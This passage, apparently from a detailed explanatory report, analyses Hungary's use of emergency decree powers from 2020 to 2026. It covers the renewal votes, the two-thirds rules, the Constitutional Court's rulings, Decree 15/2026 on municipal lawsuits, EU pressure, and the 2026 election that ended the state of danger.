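The last pandemic authorisation ran until 31 May 2022. On 24 May the alliance amended the constitution so that a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger, and the government declared one over the war in Ukraine from the next day. It then ended the pandemic emergency, effective 1 June. Orbán called the war "a constant threat to Hungary", as DW's *Hungary's Orban extends emergency powers, points to Ukraine* (2022) reports.

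The war brought refugees and economic trouble to Hungary, but the government managed with its pandemic powers for the first three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It needed a new legal basis for its decrees only when the pandemic one was about to expire.

Ending the pandemic emergency should have ended the pandemic decrees, but the government kept 37 of them in force under the war emergency. By the Helsinki Committee's count, 19 of the 37 dated from well before the war, mostly from 2021. One, issued in November 2020 as a measure against the epidemic, gave public authorities more time to answer freedom of information requests, and the government kept it as a measure against the effects of the war.

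Parliament authorised the extension of the war decrees on 8 June 2022, just within the 15-day limit. The vote was 116 to 43, according to XpatLoop's *War-Related Special Legal Order Extended In Hungary Until Nov 1* (2022). At least 19 of the alliance's members, who now held 135 seats, did not vote for the bill, but it needed only a simple majority of the members present, about 80 votes. In an update published in Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* (2022), the Helsinki Committee wrote that the Act removed even the last "formal and symbolic safeguards" of parliamentary oversight.

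### Renewal every 180 days

From 1 November 2022, a state of danger could last only 30 days unless two-thirds of the members of parliament present voted to extend it. A law of 24 October allowed extensions of up to 180 days. It passed by 142 votes to 31, with six abstentions, according to XpatLoop's *'Emergency Powers' Extended to 180 from 30 Days for Gov't in Hungary* (2022). Telex's *State of danger can now be extended by up to 180 days* (2022) notes that there was no limit on the number of extensions.

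For the first time, each renewal needed a supermajority. Parliament changed the date in Act XLII of 2022, and the government then extended the state of danger by decree up to that date. The central provision in the Hungarian Parliament's text of the spring 2023 renewal is a single sentence authorising the government to extend the state of danger until 25 November 2023.

The two-thirds rule did not bring the government and the opposition closer together. The November 2020 vote was nearly unanimous, although a simple majority was enough at the time. Under the two-thirds rule, renewals passed with vote totals that the alliance could supply alone. The vote was 132 to 58 in spring 2023 (Budapest Business Journal, *Lawmakers Mandate Gov't to Extend State of Emergency*) and 135 to 47 a year later (The Budapest Times, *Parliament authorises government to extend state of emergency until November*).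 It was 130 to 49 in November 2024 (Daily News Hungary, *Hungarian Parliament again extends the state of emergency*) and 131 to 45 on 29 April 2025 (Daily News Hungary, *Parliament prolongs state of emergency in Hungary*; date from the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, 2025). The last renewal passed by 127 to 56 on 21 October 2025 (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025).

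Only the spring 2024 vote reached 133, the minimum for two-thirds of all members. If renewal had required that many votes, the alliance would have needed nearly all its members present every six months, but no votes from outside it.

Attendance by members outside the alliance also affected the margin. In October 2025, 127 members voted for the bill and 56 voted against it, giving it five more votes than the 122 it needed. If all 64 members outside the alliance had voted against it, the bill would have needed 128 votes, one more than it received. The alliance could still have passed it by calling in its own absent members, so full attendance by its opponents would have made the renewal more inconvenient without blocking it.

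The reasons given for the renewals hardly changed. The spring 2023 bill said that the war and its consequences for Hungary had "not changed in the recent period", and the justification in spring 2025 used the same phrase. Unchanged conditions can justify an extension, but this reasoning would support renewal for as long as the war lasted, however the government used its decrees. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) found that in most cases parliament gave its authorisation "without adequate reasoning".

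In October 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Zsolt Semjén argued that the government still needed the emergency to support people fleeing Ukraine. Telex contrasted this argument with the government's treatment of refugees from Transcarpathia, the Ukrainian region bordering Hungary. The government did not classify the region as affected by war, so families from there had no right to state housing, and several had become homeless in Hungary the year before.

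### What the government used the power for

The government issued 1,109 emergency decrees from 2020 to 2024, according to figures the Helsinki Committee compiled, partly from a legal publisher's statistics.

| Year | All government decrees | Emergency decrees among them | Emergency share, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 732 | 257 | 35% |
| 2021 | 832 | 286 | 34% |
| 2022 | 637 | 267 | 42% |
| 2023 | 688 | 203 | 30% |
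| 2024 | 494 | 96 | 19% |

The totals include trivial decrees as well as sweeping ones, and the Helsinki Committee accepts that a good part of the pandemic decrees concerned the pandemic. But the number of decrees did not closely follow the course of the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. The government issued more emergency decrees in 2022 than in 2020, and 82 of the 2022 decrees came in November and December, when the fighting in Ukraine had moved further east. *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)* (Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, 2025) adds that the government typically gave no official justification for its decrees, and that many had no direct connection with managing a crisis.

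One such decree weakened a teachers' strike. In early 2022 the teachers' unions planned to strike from 16 March for better pay and conditions. Hungarian law requires minimum services in schools during a strike, and if the two sides cannot agree on them, either can ask a court to decide. The unions were about to do so when, on 11 February, the government used its pandemic powers to set the minimum services by emergency decree, so the court could no longer decide them. According to the Helsinki Committee, the services were so extensive that teachers could not hold a strike that was both lawful and effective.

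A month earlier, another pandemic decree had lifted tax secrecy so that the tax authority could write to families due an unusually generous refund. The letter, signed by the prime minister, went out a week before the election campaign began.

The war decrees covered an equally wide range. In June 2025 the government prohibited banks from removing cash machines, one of several measures that the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) describes as unrelated to the emergency. That September, another decree gave the justice minister full access to the files of an investigation into alleged crimes at a youth detention centre. The decree also allowed the minister to disclose details of the case, Telex reported. The government could perhaps have defended the rule on cash machines, since the permitted purposes of emergency decrees included the stability of the national economy, but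 it is hard to see how access to the investigation files related to the war.

With two-thirds of the seats, the alliance could have passed almost any of these measures as Acts. Decrees were faster, as Ukrinform's *Hungary prolongs state of emergency over war in Ukraine* notes, and the government did not have to consult the public or defend them in a parliamentary debate before they took effect. Speed can matter even to a government sure of winning the vote. The decree on strikes took effect before the unions went to court, and a bill on strikes would have meant debating teachers' pay in parliament a few weeks before an election.

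### Turning decrees into statutes

An emergency decree ends with the emergency at the latest, so a sunset clause on the emergency also limits every decree issued under it. Acts have no such limit, and from 2020 onwards the alliance repeatedly moved measures from decrees into Acts. Act LVIII did this for the first pandemic decrees, and Act L of 2025 did it for a long list of war decrees. The title of Act L describes it as raising emergency decrees to the level of an Act, and Act XIV of 2026 has the same title. The European Commission concludes that the governing majority converted most of the emergency measures in this way.

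For example, the government had used its emergency powers to restrict exports of building materials, set compulsory production volumes for the industry and charge extra mining royalties of up to 90 per cent of turnover. According to the Commission, these measures were part of a pattern of rules that mainly burdened foreign-owned companies. Act L made the measures permanent in June 2025. In January 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the extra royalties broke EU law.

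Converting the decrees into Acts gave parliament a vote on their content, which critics had complained it never had. An Act is also the proper place for a measure worth keeping. But parliament voted on large packages of measures that were already in force, and a later government that wanted to undo them would have to pass its own Act, with a two-thirds majority for any cardinal part, instead of waiting for the emergency to expire.

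The government's explanation for Act L also conflicted with its case for renewing the emergency. It submitted the bill on 22 April 2025, saying Russia and Ukraine would probably agree to a ceasefire, which implied that the state of danger might soon end. A week later the alliance voted to prolong the state of danger because the war had not changed.

### What the renewal debates achieved

To some extent, the renewals gave the opposition the regular occasions for public questioning that the Helsinki Committee had hoped for in March 2020. When parliament considered Act XLII in November 2022, eight Democratic Coalition members proposed deleting the first decree on the list the bill would approve, according to a committee report (Hungarian Parliament, 2022). Parliament held a general debate on the last renewal on 7 October 2025, two weeks before the vote. A state secretary from the justice ministry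 presented the bill, and the opposition could reply.

Gárdos-Orosz and Burján find that between 2020 and 2024, despite these debates, parliament did not examine whether any of the decrees was necessary or proportionate. After November 2022 it also had less occasion to do so, because decrees stayed in force until the emergency ended and no longer needed its consent after 15 days. Renewal votes therefore concerned the emergency as a whole, although opposition members could still use the debate to criticise individual decrees, such as the one on teachers' strikes.

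No renewal failed, and there is no sign that a debate made the government shorten an extension or give up a decree. But the debates put the government's reasons on the public record, so anyone could see that it gave the same reasons in 2023 and 2025.

The end dates mattered more in practice than the debates, but only once the alliance risked losing its seats. Telex pointed out in October 2025 that if no party won two-thirds of seats in the April 2026 election, no one could extend the state of danger, and the remaining emergency decrees would expire on 14 May. The alliance lost the election, and the new government let the emergency lapse, although it had the two-thirds majority needed to extend it.

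## How the same majority rewrote the rules and chose the judges

The two-thirds rule for renewing the emergency, in force from November 2022, came from the Ninth Amendment to the constitution, which the alliance had the votes to pass alone. Parliament adopted it in December 2020, during an emergency, and two later amendments changed the same rules again. Electing Constitutional Court judges also required two-thirds of all members, so the alliance controlled both the wording of the limits on its emergency powers and the choice of the judges who enforced them.

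### Three amendments to the emergency rules

Once two-thirds of all members of parliament have voted for a constitutional amendment, little can stop it. *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Ministry of Justice's English translation of the constitution as it stood in July 2026, sets out the procedure. The president can ask the Constitutional Court whether parliament followed the correct procedure, but must sign the amendment if it did. The Court cannot reject an amendment because of its content. The procedure also does not prevent parliament from amending the emergency rules during an emergency.

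| Rule on the state of danger | Early 2020 | From November 2022 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Natural disaster or industrial accident | Any serious incident endangering life and property; war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country | Unchanged |
| Who declares and ends it | Government | Government | Government |
| First period | No limit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Vote to extend the emergency | None | Two-thirds of members present | Two-thirds of members present |
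| Vote to let decrees override Acts | None, within the limits of a cardinal act | None, within the limits of a cardinal act | Two-thirds of members present, for a definite period |
| How long a decree lasts | 15 days, or longer with the consent of more than half of members present | Until the emergency ends | Until the emergency ends |

The Ninth Amendment reduced the six special legal orders to three: the state of war, the state of emergency and the state of danger. It also loosened the definition of the state of danger by making natural disasters and industrial accidents examples of a "serious incident". An epidemic now clearly qualified, as it had not in March 2020. The amendment was due to take effect in July 2023, but the alliance brought the date forward to 1 November 2022. Even with the earlier date, the rules in force in 2020 applied for the rest of the pandemic emergency.

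The Ninth Amendment gave parliament a vote on extending an emergency but removed its vote on keeping decrees in force beyond 15 days. Decrees now lasted for the whole emergency unless the government or parliament repealed them. Section 3 of the Coronavirus Act had made the same change to decrees for a single emergency, and the amendment made it permanent.

Parliament can repeal a decree by a simple majority, and the government may not issue the same decree again unless circumstances have changed substantially. These rules are clearer than the 2020 text, but they help only a parliament whose majority disagrees with the government.

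In March 2020 the government had argued against a deadline on the grounds that parliament might be unable to meet. The constitution now also covers that case. If the Speaker, the president of the Constitutional Court and the prime minister all agree that parliament cannot meet, the president of the republic can authorise the extension, and parliament reviews the decision at its first sitting afterwards.

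The Tenth Amendment, which allowed the war emergency of May 2022, added new grounds but did not change the votes.

Before the Fifteenth Amendment took effect in January 2026, declaring a state of danger was enough to let the government override Acts by decree. Since then, the government has also needed authorisation from two-thirds of the members present, for a definite period. Hetzmann (2025), in *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*, describes the change as a significant overhaul that narrowed the government's ability to rule by decree.

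In practice the government already had the votes. On 3 February 2026 it issued an emergency decree to stop a group of lawsuits, citing an authorisation in Act XLII of 2022, the Act behind the six-monthly renewals. The decree had no connection with the war in Ukraine, so an authorisation meant to limit the government evidently left it wide discretion. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) concludes that the safeguard "remains largely illusory in practice" while the government has a stable two-thirds majority.

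### The case for the reform

The reform's defenders had reasonable arguments. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, who are critical of the result, report that scholars had long found the old system too complex and its categories poorly matched. Supporters of the Ninth Amendment argued that no one can list all future crises. Hybrid attacks, for example, may threaten the state without an invasion or the use of weapons, and broader definitions would let the state respond to them lawfully. The epidemic illustrated the problem, since the old text had left the legal basis for the whole 2020 emergency in doubt.

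These arguments justify broader definitions and fewer categories, but not why the government needed more power within each category. Under the old rules, a National Defence Council would have taken over during a war or threat of war. Its members would have included the leaders of all the parliamentary groups, including the opposition's. The Ninth Amendment abolished the council and gave its powers to the government.

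The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the constitutional amendments adopted by the Hungarian parliament* (2021) found that this was not in itself contrary to European standards. But it concentrated emergency powers in the executive, and the amendment's explanatory memorandum did not say why this was necessary. The Venice Commission called this concentration of power something that "cannot be considered an encouraging sign". It also warned that the amendment left most details to cardinal acts, which could raise serious questions about how far emergency powers would reach. (By July 2026 the constitution required only an ordinary Act for these details.)

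The legal scholar Mészáros (2022) is harsher, arguing that the government used, or abused, its two-thirds majority to rewrite the emergency rules at the end of 2020, when Hungary was recording 5,000 or more new infections on some days, and that it was also moving emergency tools into ordinary law, which laid the foundations for permanent government by decree. The later renewals fit this description, although no one in December 2020 could have known that a war would be used to justify them.

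### Whom the stricter votes would bind

The new thresholds would have restrained a government with a smaller majority. Suppose a party has 110 of the 199 seats and every member attends. Under the rules of early 2020, it could declare a state of danger and extend its decrees indefinitely with its own votes, as long as it kept to the closed list of permitted measures. From November 2022, it could still declare the emergency alone, but it would need 133 votes to continue after 30 days, 23 of them from other parties. From January 2026, it would need those 23 votes to override any Act. Fidesz–KDNP, with 135 seats, needed no outside votes under any of these rules.

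The Fifteenth Amendment took effect about three months before an election that the alliance was in danger of losing. If another party had won with an ordinary majority, it could not have used the power that Fidesz had used for most of the previous six years. This may have been part of the purpose, but the timing alone does not settle the motive. The amendment would equally have bound Fidesz if it had won without two-thirds, and critics had been asking for tighter parliamentary control since 2020. The election's winner also had two-thirds, so the rule did not restrict it.

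Cardinal acts create the same imbalance across a much wider range of subjects. The European Commission found in 2026 that Hungary still used them more than was strictly necessary, even for detailed rules, and that this made future reforms difficult.

*Some Constitutional Dimensions of Legislation with Supermajority in an Illiberal Context* (Szentgáli-Tóth, 2025) traces some of this to the mid-1990s, when parliament tried to amend parts of two-thirds laws by a simple majority, arguing that those parts were not essential. The Constitutional Court ruled that this was not allowed. The area covered by two-thirds laws could therefore grow but not shrink, which the lawyers András Jakab and Péter Cserne called a "one-way street". The rule at first protected minorities, because a government could not avoid the two-thirds requirement by calling a provision unimportant, but after 2010 it protected what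 one party had enacted by itself.

The constitution adopted in 2011 made it a little clearer which sections of an Act are cardinal, meaning they need a two-thirds vote, by having each Act list them. Szentgáli-Tóth argues that the Constitutional Court can still decide whether a section belongs on the list, and that a more active and less politically engaged Court could narrow the cardinal field by interpretation. A government without a two-thirds majority would then have more room to govern without a constitutional amendment. This depends on the judges, whom parliament also elects by a two-thirds vote.

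### How parliament chose the overseers

The Fundamental Law of 2011 provided for 15 constitutional judges with twelve-year terms, three times as long as a parliament's. The long term is meant to make judges independent of the majority that chose them, but it also keeps them in office long after that majority has lost power.

Before 2010, a government with two-thirds of the seats could elect judges by itself, but it needed other parties' agreement to nominate them. A parliamentary committee made the nominations, and each party in parliament had one member on it, whatever its size. In its first months in power, the alliance gave parties seats on the committee in proportion to their strength, so it could then nominate judges without other parties' support.

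Events after the alliance lost its two-thirds majority support this reading. In 2016 it needed outside votes to fill four vacancies on the Court, so it made a deal with LMP, a small green party. Marcel Szabó, one of the four judges elected that year, later wrote the Court's sharpest criticism of an emergency decree. One example does not prove that negotiated appointments produce independent judges, but the two-thirds threshold worked as its designers intended while no one could meet it alone.

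By 2026 the alliance had again filled several seats on its own. The Court's president, Péter Polt, had been prosecutor general for 15 years, and another judge, Csaba Hende, had been Orbán's defence minister. Many constitutional courts include former politicians, who can still be fair judges, but in most of these courts no single party can choose all the judges.

Parliament also elects the head of the State Audit Office by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The office checks how the government spends public money, and its head serves for twelve years. A candidate for president of the republic needs two-thirds in the first round, but in the second round whoever gets the most votes wins, so any governing majority can elect a president.

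The president can send an Act to the Constitutional Court before signing it, but cannot do this with a decree. In February 2026, critics said the president should have referred the decree on lawsuits to the Court. Sándor Palace, the president's office, replied that the constitution gave the president no power to do so. This was correct, as the constitution mentions only Acts and amendments. Governing by decree therefore let the government avoid one of the reviews that a bill could face.

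### The Court's record on emergency decrees

In March 2020 the Constitutional Court said that the crisis increased its members' responsibility. According to Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, it then upheld all the pandemic rules it reviewed.

The Constitutional Court rejected one of the opposition's main challenges without considering its substance. The government had moved motor vehicle tax revenue from local councils to a central epidemic fund, and a quarter of the members of parliament asked the Court to review the decree. They argued that councils needed the money because the epidemic had given them new duties. In July 2020 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because Article 37(4) of the constitution severely limits its power to review rules on the central budget while public debt is high.

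In the same month the Court upheld the new scaremongering offence but interpreted it as applying only to people who knew that the facts they spread were false or distorted, and not to critical opinions. This gave people some protection by leaving police and prosecutors less room to treat criticism as a crime. Critics said that if the provision was too broad, the Court should have struck it down, and that by rewriting its meaning the judges were acting as legislators.

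The Court was more deferential about demonstrations. During a general ban on gatherings, police fined protesters who drove through Budapest in their own cars, displaying banners and honking. An ordinary court reduced the fines, and the protesters complained to the Constitutional Court that they had exercised their freedom of expression without exposing anyone to infection. In 2021 the Court dismissed the complaints, holding that it could not judge whether public health made the ban necessary. Five judges wrote separate opinions. Necessity is the main legal condition for emergency measures, so a court that cannot assess it seems to have little left to review.

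In two decisions in 2024, the Court moved towards a stricter test and began to ask whether measures were necessary or proportionate, as well as whether they were temporary. But Gárdos-Orosz and Burján call these attempts sporadic, and the next year's figures support that description. The European Commission reports that the Court considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025 and did not decide on the substance of any of them. The Court rejected nine on formal grounds and discontinued the other 15 because the challenged rule was no longer in force.

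Much of this record can be explained by things other than loyalty to the government. The Court can review an emergency decree only when it receives a petition, and it must stay within the petition's terms, as the government elected in 2026 also told the Commission. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján counted only nine constitutional complaints in 2020. Hundreds followed in the next two years, but many raised the same questions about compulsory vaccination and employment. Courts are also cautious about second-guessing doctors and ministers in an epidemic, and it is normal for a court to end a case because the disputed rule is no longer in force.

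But the alliance had created some of these limits itself. It introduced the restriction on budget cases in 2010, after the Court struck down one of its tax laws. It also decided who could petition the Court, and the opposition could do so only if a quarter of the members of parliament acted together. The government could also end a case by repealing the decree or turning it into an Act, which the complainant would then have to challenge separately. It is impossible to say how many of the 15 discontinued cases ended this way, but parliament converted a long list of war decrees into Acts that year.

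A court with no loyalty to the government might therefore have reached fairly similar results. The decisions on the merits are better evidence of excessive deference, especially the one on demonstrations, where the Court had jurisdiction and a live dispute but still declined to examine whether the ban was necessary.

### Decree 15/2026

The decree of 3 February 2026 intervened directly in the courts' work. Hungarian municipalities with high business tax revenue pay the state a "solidarity contribution" meant to support poorer ones. At least four municipalities, including Budapest, had sued over the amounts charged for 2023 to 2025. Opposition parties or independents led all four, according to *Hungary: Blocking Lawsuits Undermines Rule of Law* (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In 2025 the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, confirmed that the ordinary courts could hear such disputes.

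Decree 15/2026 overrode that ruling. It reclassified the setting and collection of the contribution as technical parts of carrying out the budget, so that no one could challenge either in court. It also ordered judges to end cases already under way, with the state paying the costs. The government issued the decree under the state of danger declared over the war in Ukraine, and it took effect the next day.

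In the decree's preamble, the government relied on the Constitutional Court's finding that the contribution was constitutional. But as Human Rights Watch points out, the Court had also held that the state must impose the contribution through a fair procedure, and that the ordinary courts were responsible for ensuring this. The decree kept the contribution but removed the courts' means of checking the procedure.

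Judges resisted the decree. On 5 February the Budapest Metropolitan Court said it breached judicial independence, the right to a remedy and the ban on retroactive laws. The court kept its March hearing date and announced it would turn to both the Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice. In one municipality's case, a judge asked the Constitutional Court to find the whole decree unconstitutional (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026).

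The challenge that succeeded came from the National Judicial Council, a body that supervises the administration of the courts. It has a right to comment on draft laws that affect the justice system, and no one had shown it this draft. On 17 February it petitioned the Court to annul the provisions that dealt with court cases. The Court did so with effect from 4 February, the day they had come into force, in a decision that the Alkotmánybíróság (2026) dated 5 May and published on 12 May. (The European Commission gives 6 May.)

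By then the alliance had lost the April election and the emergency was due to expire on 13 May, so the annulment restrained the government that had issued the decree only for its last few days in power. The annulment still mattered to the municipalities, because the Court instructed lawmakers to settle what would happen to cases that judges had already closed.

The dates do not show whether the judges waited for the election. The Court wrote to the justice minister on 24 March, five weeks after the petition, and allowed 15 days for a reply. The letter arrived on 31 March, so the deadline fell after the vote, and a decision three weeks later is not slow for a constitutional court. But the Court could have written sooner if it had considered the matter urgent. In September 2025, it had dismissed the council's earlier complaint about a different reform. One defeat before the election and one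 success after it are too few to establish a pattern.

The decree's speed also limited what the Court could do. When the council has a right to comment on a rule, the law requires at least 60 days between publishing the rule and applying it. The government left one day. In this procedure, the Court can suspend a rule only in exceptional cases and only before it takes effect. If the government had observed the 60 days, the decree could not have taken effect before early April, and the Court could have suspended it before then.

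The Court annulled the provisions solely because the government had not consulted the council. It did not consider whether a government may end lawsuits against itself. One judge, Balázs Schanda, wrote separately that the decree raised other constitutional questions that lay outside the petition.

Marcel Szabó agreed with the result but not with this restraint. He argued that the decree would have been unconstitutional even if the government had consulted the council, because no one may be a judge in their own case, and the government had in effect written the judgment itself by closing the lawsuits. Szabó also found no connection, even in the broadest sense, between a dispute over municipal finances and the war. He thought this alone could have justified annulment, and that the Court could have considered it without being asked.

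On that last point, Szabó demands more of the Court than the new government does, which describes the Court as bound by the petitions it receives. The two views may be compatible, because the Court cannot open a case by itself, but once it has one, it may be able to notice an obvious defect that the petitioner did not mention. If the majority had accepted Szabó's test, it would have set a precedent against emergency decrees unrelated to the emergency. The ground it chose affects only decrees on which the council has a right to be heard.

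### Pressure from outside

European institutions could criticise all of this and in some cases penalise Hungary for it, but none could end the state of danger or annul an emergency decree. The Venice Commission's advice on the Ninth Amendment was not binding and came in July 2021, seven months after parliament adopted the amendment.

The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, issues binding judgments. A committee of the member governments checks whether states carry them out, but it relies mainly on persuasion. In June 2026 it was still calling on Hungary to implement the judgment in *Kenedi v Hungary*, a 2009 case about officials who refused to release documents even after Hungarian courts had ordered them to.

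The EU's Court of Justice has stronger powers, including fines, but it can rule only on breaches of EU law. It could therefore act against the extra mining royalties that began as an emergency measure, but not against rule by decree as such. It is also slow. In a case about Hungary's child protection law, unconnected with the emergency, the European Commission sued in December 2022 and won on 21 April 2026, after the alliance had lost the election. Statement's *Orban says Hungary will not implement EU court ruling* reports that Orbán rejected the judgment as political nine days later. In a similar case over an emergency decree, the government would probably have had years to use or replace the decree before losing.

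The EU also has a political procedure, under Article 7 of its founding treaty, for a member state that endangers the rule of law. The European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018, and it was still open in February 2026. Four-fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach. To suspend a country's voting rights, all the others must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent, so a single friendly government can block the penalty. These thresholds, which protect member states from hasty or partisan punishment, also protected the Hungarian government.

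The EU had more effect when it withheld funds and made their release depend on reforms, including reforms of the courts. But the conditions mainly concerned corruption and judicial independence, and neither the funding dispute nor the European Commission's annual reports persuaded the government to give up its decrees. The Commission criticised Hungary's use of emergency powers at length in the report that reviewed its 2025 recommendations to the country, yet none of those recommendations, which covered judges' pay, corruption, the media and civil society, concerned these powers.

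The pressure did produce one useful remedy, an Act that parliament passed in 2023 as part of Hungary's plan for obtaining EU recovery money. The judge Ágnes Czine pointed out in the May 2026 decision that the National Judicial Council could bring its complaint to the Constitutional Court only because of this Act. Before June 2023 it could not have done so. The Act strengthened a body that the alliance had not chosen, since judges elect 14 of its 15 members and the president of the Kúria holds the remaining seat.

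## The 2026 election and the end of rule by decree

Hungary's last state of danger expired on 13 May 2026, a month after the governing alliance lost a general election. The winner, the centre-right Tisza Party, had the two-thirds majority needed to renew it alone but chose not to, so the two-thirds rule did not force the expiry. If Tisza had won less than two-thirds of the seats, it would have needed votes from other parties to renew.

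### The election of 12 April

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, is a former Fidesz member who turned against the party in early 2024, after Hungary's president had to resign over a pardon. Within months Tisza was Fidesz's main challenger. Most of the older opposition parties stayed out of the 2026 election because they had lost many districts in the past by splitting the vote. Turnout was 79 per cent, the highest since the end of communist rule.

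| Party | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats | Seats under a purely proportional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 141 | 70.9% | About 109 |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 38.6% | 52 | 26.1% | About 79 |
| Mi Hazánk | 5.6% | 6 | 3.0% | About 11 |

The electoral system that had favoured Fidesz now favoured Tisza. Tisza's share of the list vote was slightly smaller than that of Fidesz–KDNP in 2022, but it won six more seats than the alliance had won then. The last column of the table divides all 199 seats among the three parties in proportion to their list votes. On that basis Tisza would have had a comfortable majority but would have been 24 seats short of two-thirds. (This is only a rough guide, because under a proportional system the smaller parties would have had less reason to withdraw.)

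### How the emergency lapsed

The new parliament met on 9 May and elected Magyar prime minister by 140 votes to 54, with one abstention, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). The old parliament had last renewed the state of danger in October 2025, and it was due to end four days after the vote. The European Commission records that the new government let it expire.

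The government did not need to scrap anything for the state of emergency to end. Some reports, such as European Pravda's *Hungary’s Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026), gave Magyar a more active part, but in the statement it quotes, he said only that the emergency "is ending", and with it the rule by decree introduced six years earlier. The remaining emergency decrees ended too, but the measures the alliance had already turned into Acts stayed in force.

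The expiry date probably made little difference to this outcome. Even under the 2020 rules, a new government could have ended the state of danger whenever it chose, and this one wanted to. But because of the expiry date, an emergency in 2026 ended unless the government won a vote to continue it, whereas in 2020 it continued until the government ended it.

### If no party had won two-thirds

If Tisza had won 109 seats, Fidesz–KDNP 79 and Mi Hazánk 11, Magyar would have needed 133 votes to extend the emergency with every member present, 24 more than his party had. Even with all of Mi Hazánk's votes, he would have needed at least 13 from Fidesz–KDNP, which could have demanded a shorter extension or limits on the decrees in return. Without a deal, the emergency would have lapsed.

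The same would have applied to Orbán if Fidesz had come first with an ordinary majority. He would have needed votes from Tisza, which had little reason to give them. For the first time since the renewals began, the two-thirds rule would have forced a government to bargain with its opponents.

The rule had a weak point even then, because it counts only members present. If all 79 Fidesz–KDNP members had boycotted the vote, the remaining 120 would have been enough for a quorum, and Tisza, with 109 members, would have needed only 80 votes. To block a renewal, the opposition has to attend and vote against it. This is a practical concern because Fidesz and the KDNP boycotted an important vote in July 2026, though that vote was on a constitutional amendment, where absences make no difference.

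A government without a two-thirds majority might also have tried to restart the emergency, as the Orbán government did in February 2021. It could still declare a new state of danger for 30 days by itself. But since January 2026 it has needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present to authorise decrees that override Acts. Without those votes, it could not have used the power that made the earlier emergencies useful.

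The two-thirds rule could therefore restrain a government only if the emergency ended by default and the governing party could lose its two-thirds majority in an election. From November 2022 onwards, the emergency had expiry dates, but these had no effect while the alliance had enough votes to pass every renewal.

### Emergency powers and the fairness of the election

A state of danger does not stop a general election. Under Article 55 of the constitution (Ministry of Justice translation), only a state of war or a state of emergency does. During either, no one may hold or call a general election, and the sitting parliament stays in office until a new one is elected within 90 days of the end of the war or emergency.

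Parliament can declare a state of war by a vote of two-thirds of all members, and "danger of war" is one of the permitted grounds. Before the election the alliance had 135 seats, two more than it needed, and Orbán had been describing the war in Ukraine as a constant threat to Hungary since 2022. The alliance could have tried to use such a declaration to postpone the election, but it did not. It may have expected to win, feared the reaction at home and in the EU, or regarded the step as illegitimate. The two-thirds requirement did not prevent the attempt, so the election that ended the alliance's power took place partly because the alliance allowed it.

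The campaign was uneven, but mostly for reasons other than emergency decrees. Parliament had set the electoral formula and the district map through legislation, and it changed the map in December 2024. Budapest lost two of its 18 districts and the surrounding Pest County gained two. The government cited the 2022 census, while the opposition suspected that the change was meant to weaken opposition parties. When the Socialists withdrew from the race in February 2026, they called the electoral system "legalised cheating". The European Commission found no progress towards distributing state advertising fairly, and reported that several journalists had faced serious obstacles in their work during much of the period it reviewed.

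Emergency powers also played a part in this, as with the decree on municipal lawsuits two months before the vote and the letter about tax refunds before the 2022 campaign. No one knows how many votes such measures changed. Rule by decree may have had a larger effect by reducing the importance of parliament, where the opposition could challenge the government in public.

Each main party accused the other of fraud before the vote, but Orbán conceded on election night. His defeat proves that the alliance could lose, which some of its critics had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the contest was fair, because a close election would have been a harder test of the system. Tisza won by more than 14 percentage points, far more than the 3- or 4-point lead that one think tank thought a united opposition would need in 2022 to match Fidesz's seats.

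### Another party with two-thirds

With 141 seats, Tisza can meet every two-thirds requirement in the constitution by itself. It can amend the constitution with eight of its members absent. Under the text in force on 19 July 2026, two-thirds of the members present can still extend a state of danger, and there is no limit on the number of extensions. If all 58 members from other parties vote against an extension, Tisza needs 116 votes, so 25 of its own members could stay away.

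Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, compares Hungary with Poland, Senegal and Zambia, where voters also removed governments that had weakened democracy. He points out that Tisza has unusually sweeping power and governs without the constraints that coalitions often face. After four months, he judges the government favourably and credits it with serious democratic intentions. He describes its task as enormous because Fidesz designed its system to outlast its own time in office.

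The opposition can still resist by applying to the Constitutional Court, an option its predecessors could barely use. An application requires 50 members of parliament, which in 2020 meant nearly the whole opposition. Fidesz–KDNP has 52, so it can apply alone, and it chose most of the court's judges.

The government quickly used its majority to amend the constitution, in June limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served. According to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, this in practice prevents Orbán from returning to the post. The limit also applies to Magyar, who has only just taken office.

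### The Seventeenth Amendment

A larger change followed on 13 July, when parliament adopted the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz and the KDNP boycotted the vote, calling the amendment anti-democratic (New Vision, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026), but they had too few seats to block it.

The best-known provision removed the president of the republic, Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz-controlled parliament had elected in 2024. Magyar had given him until the end of May to resign. The amendment ended his mandate the day after it took effect. Earlier press reports had described a procedure for removing him if he refused to sign the amendment. His successor serves until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most.

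Sulyok signed the amendment, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. He was right about the law, since a president cannot reject an amendment for its content.

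The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, including those already in office. Any who had passed that age had to leave on 1 September. Judges elected in future will serve nine years instead of twelve. Parliament still elects them by a two-thirds vote of all members, so Tisza can fill every vacancy without other parties' support.

The amendment made several other changes:

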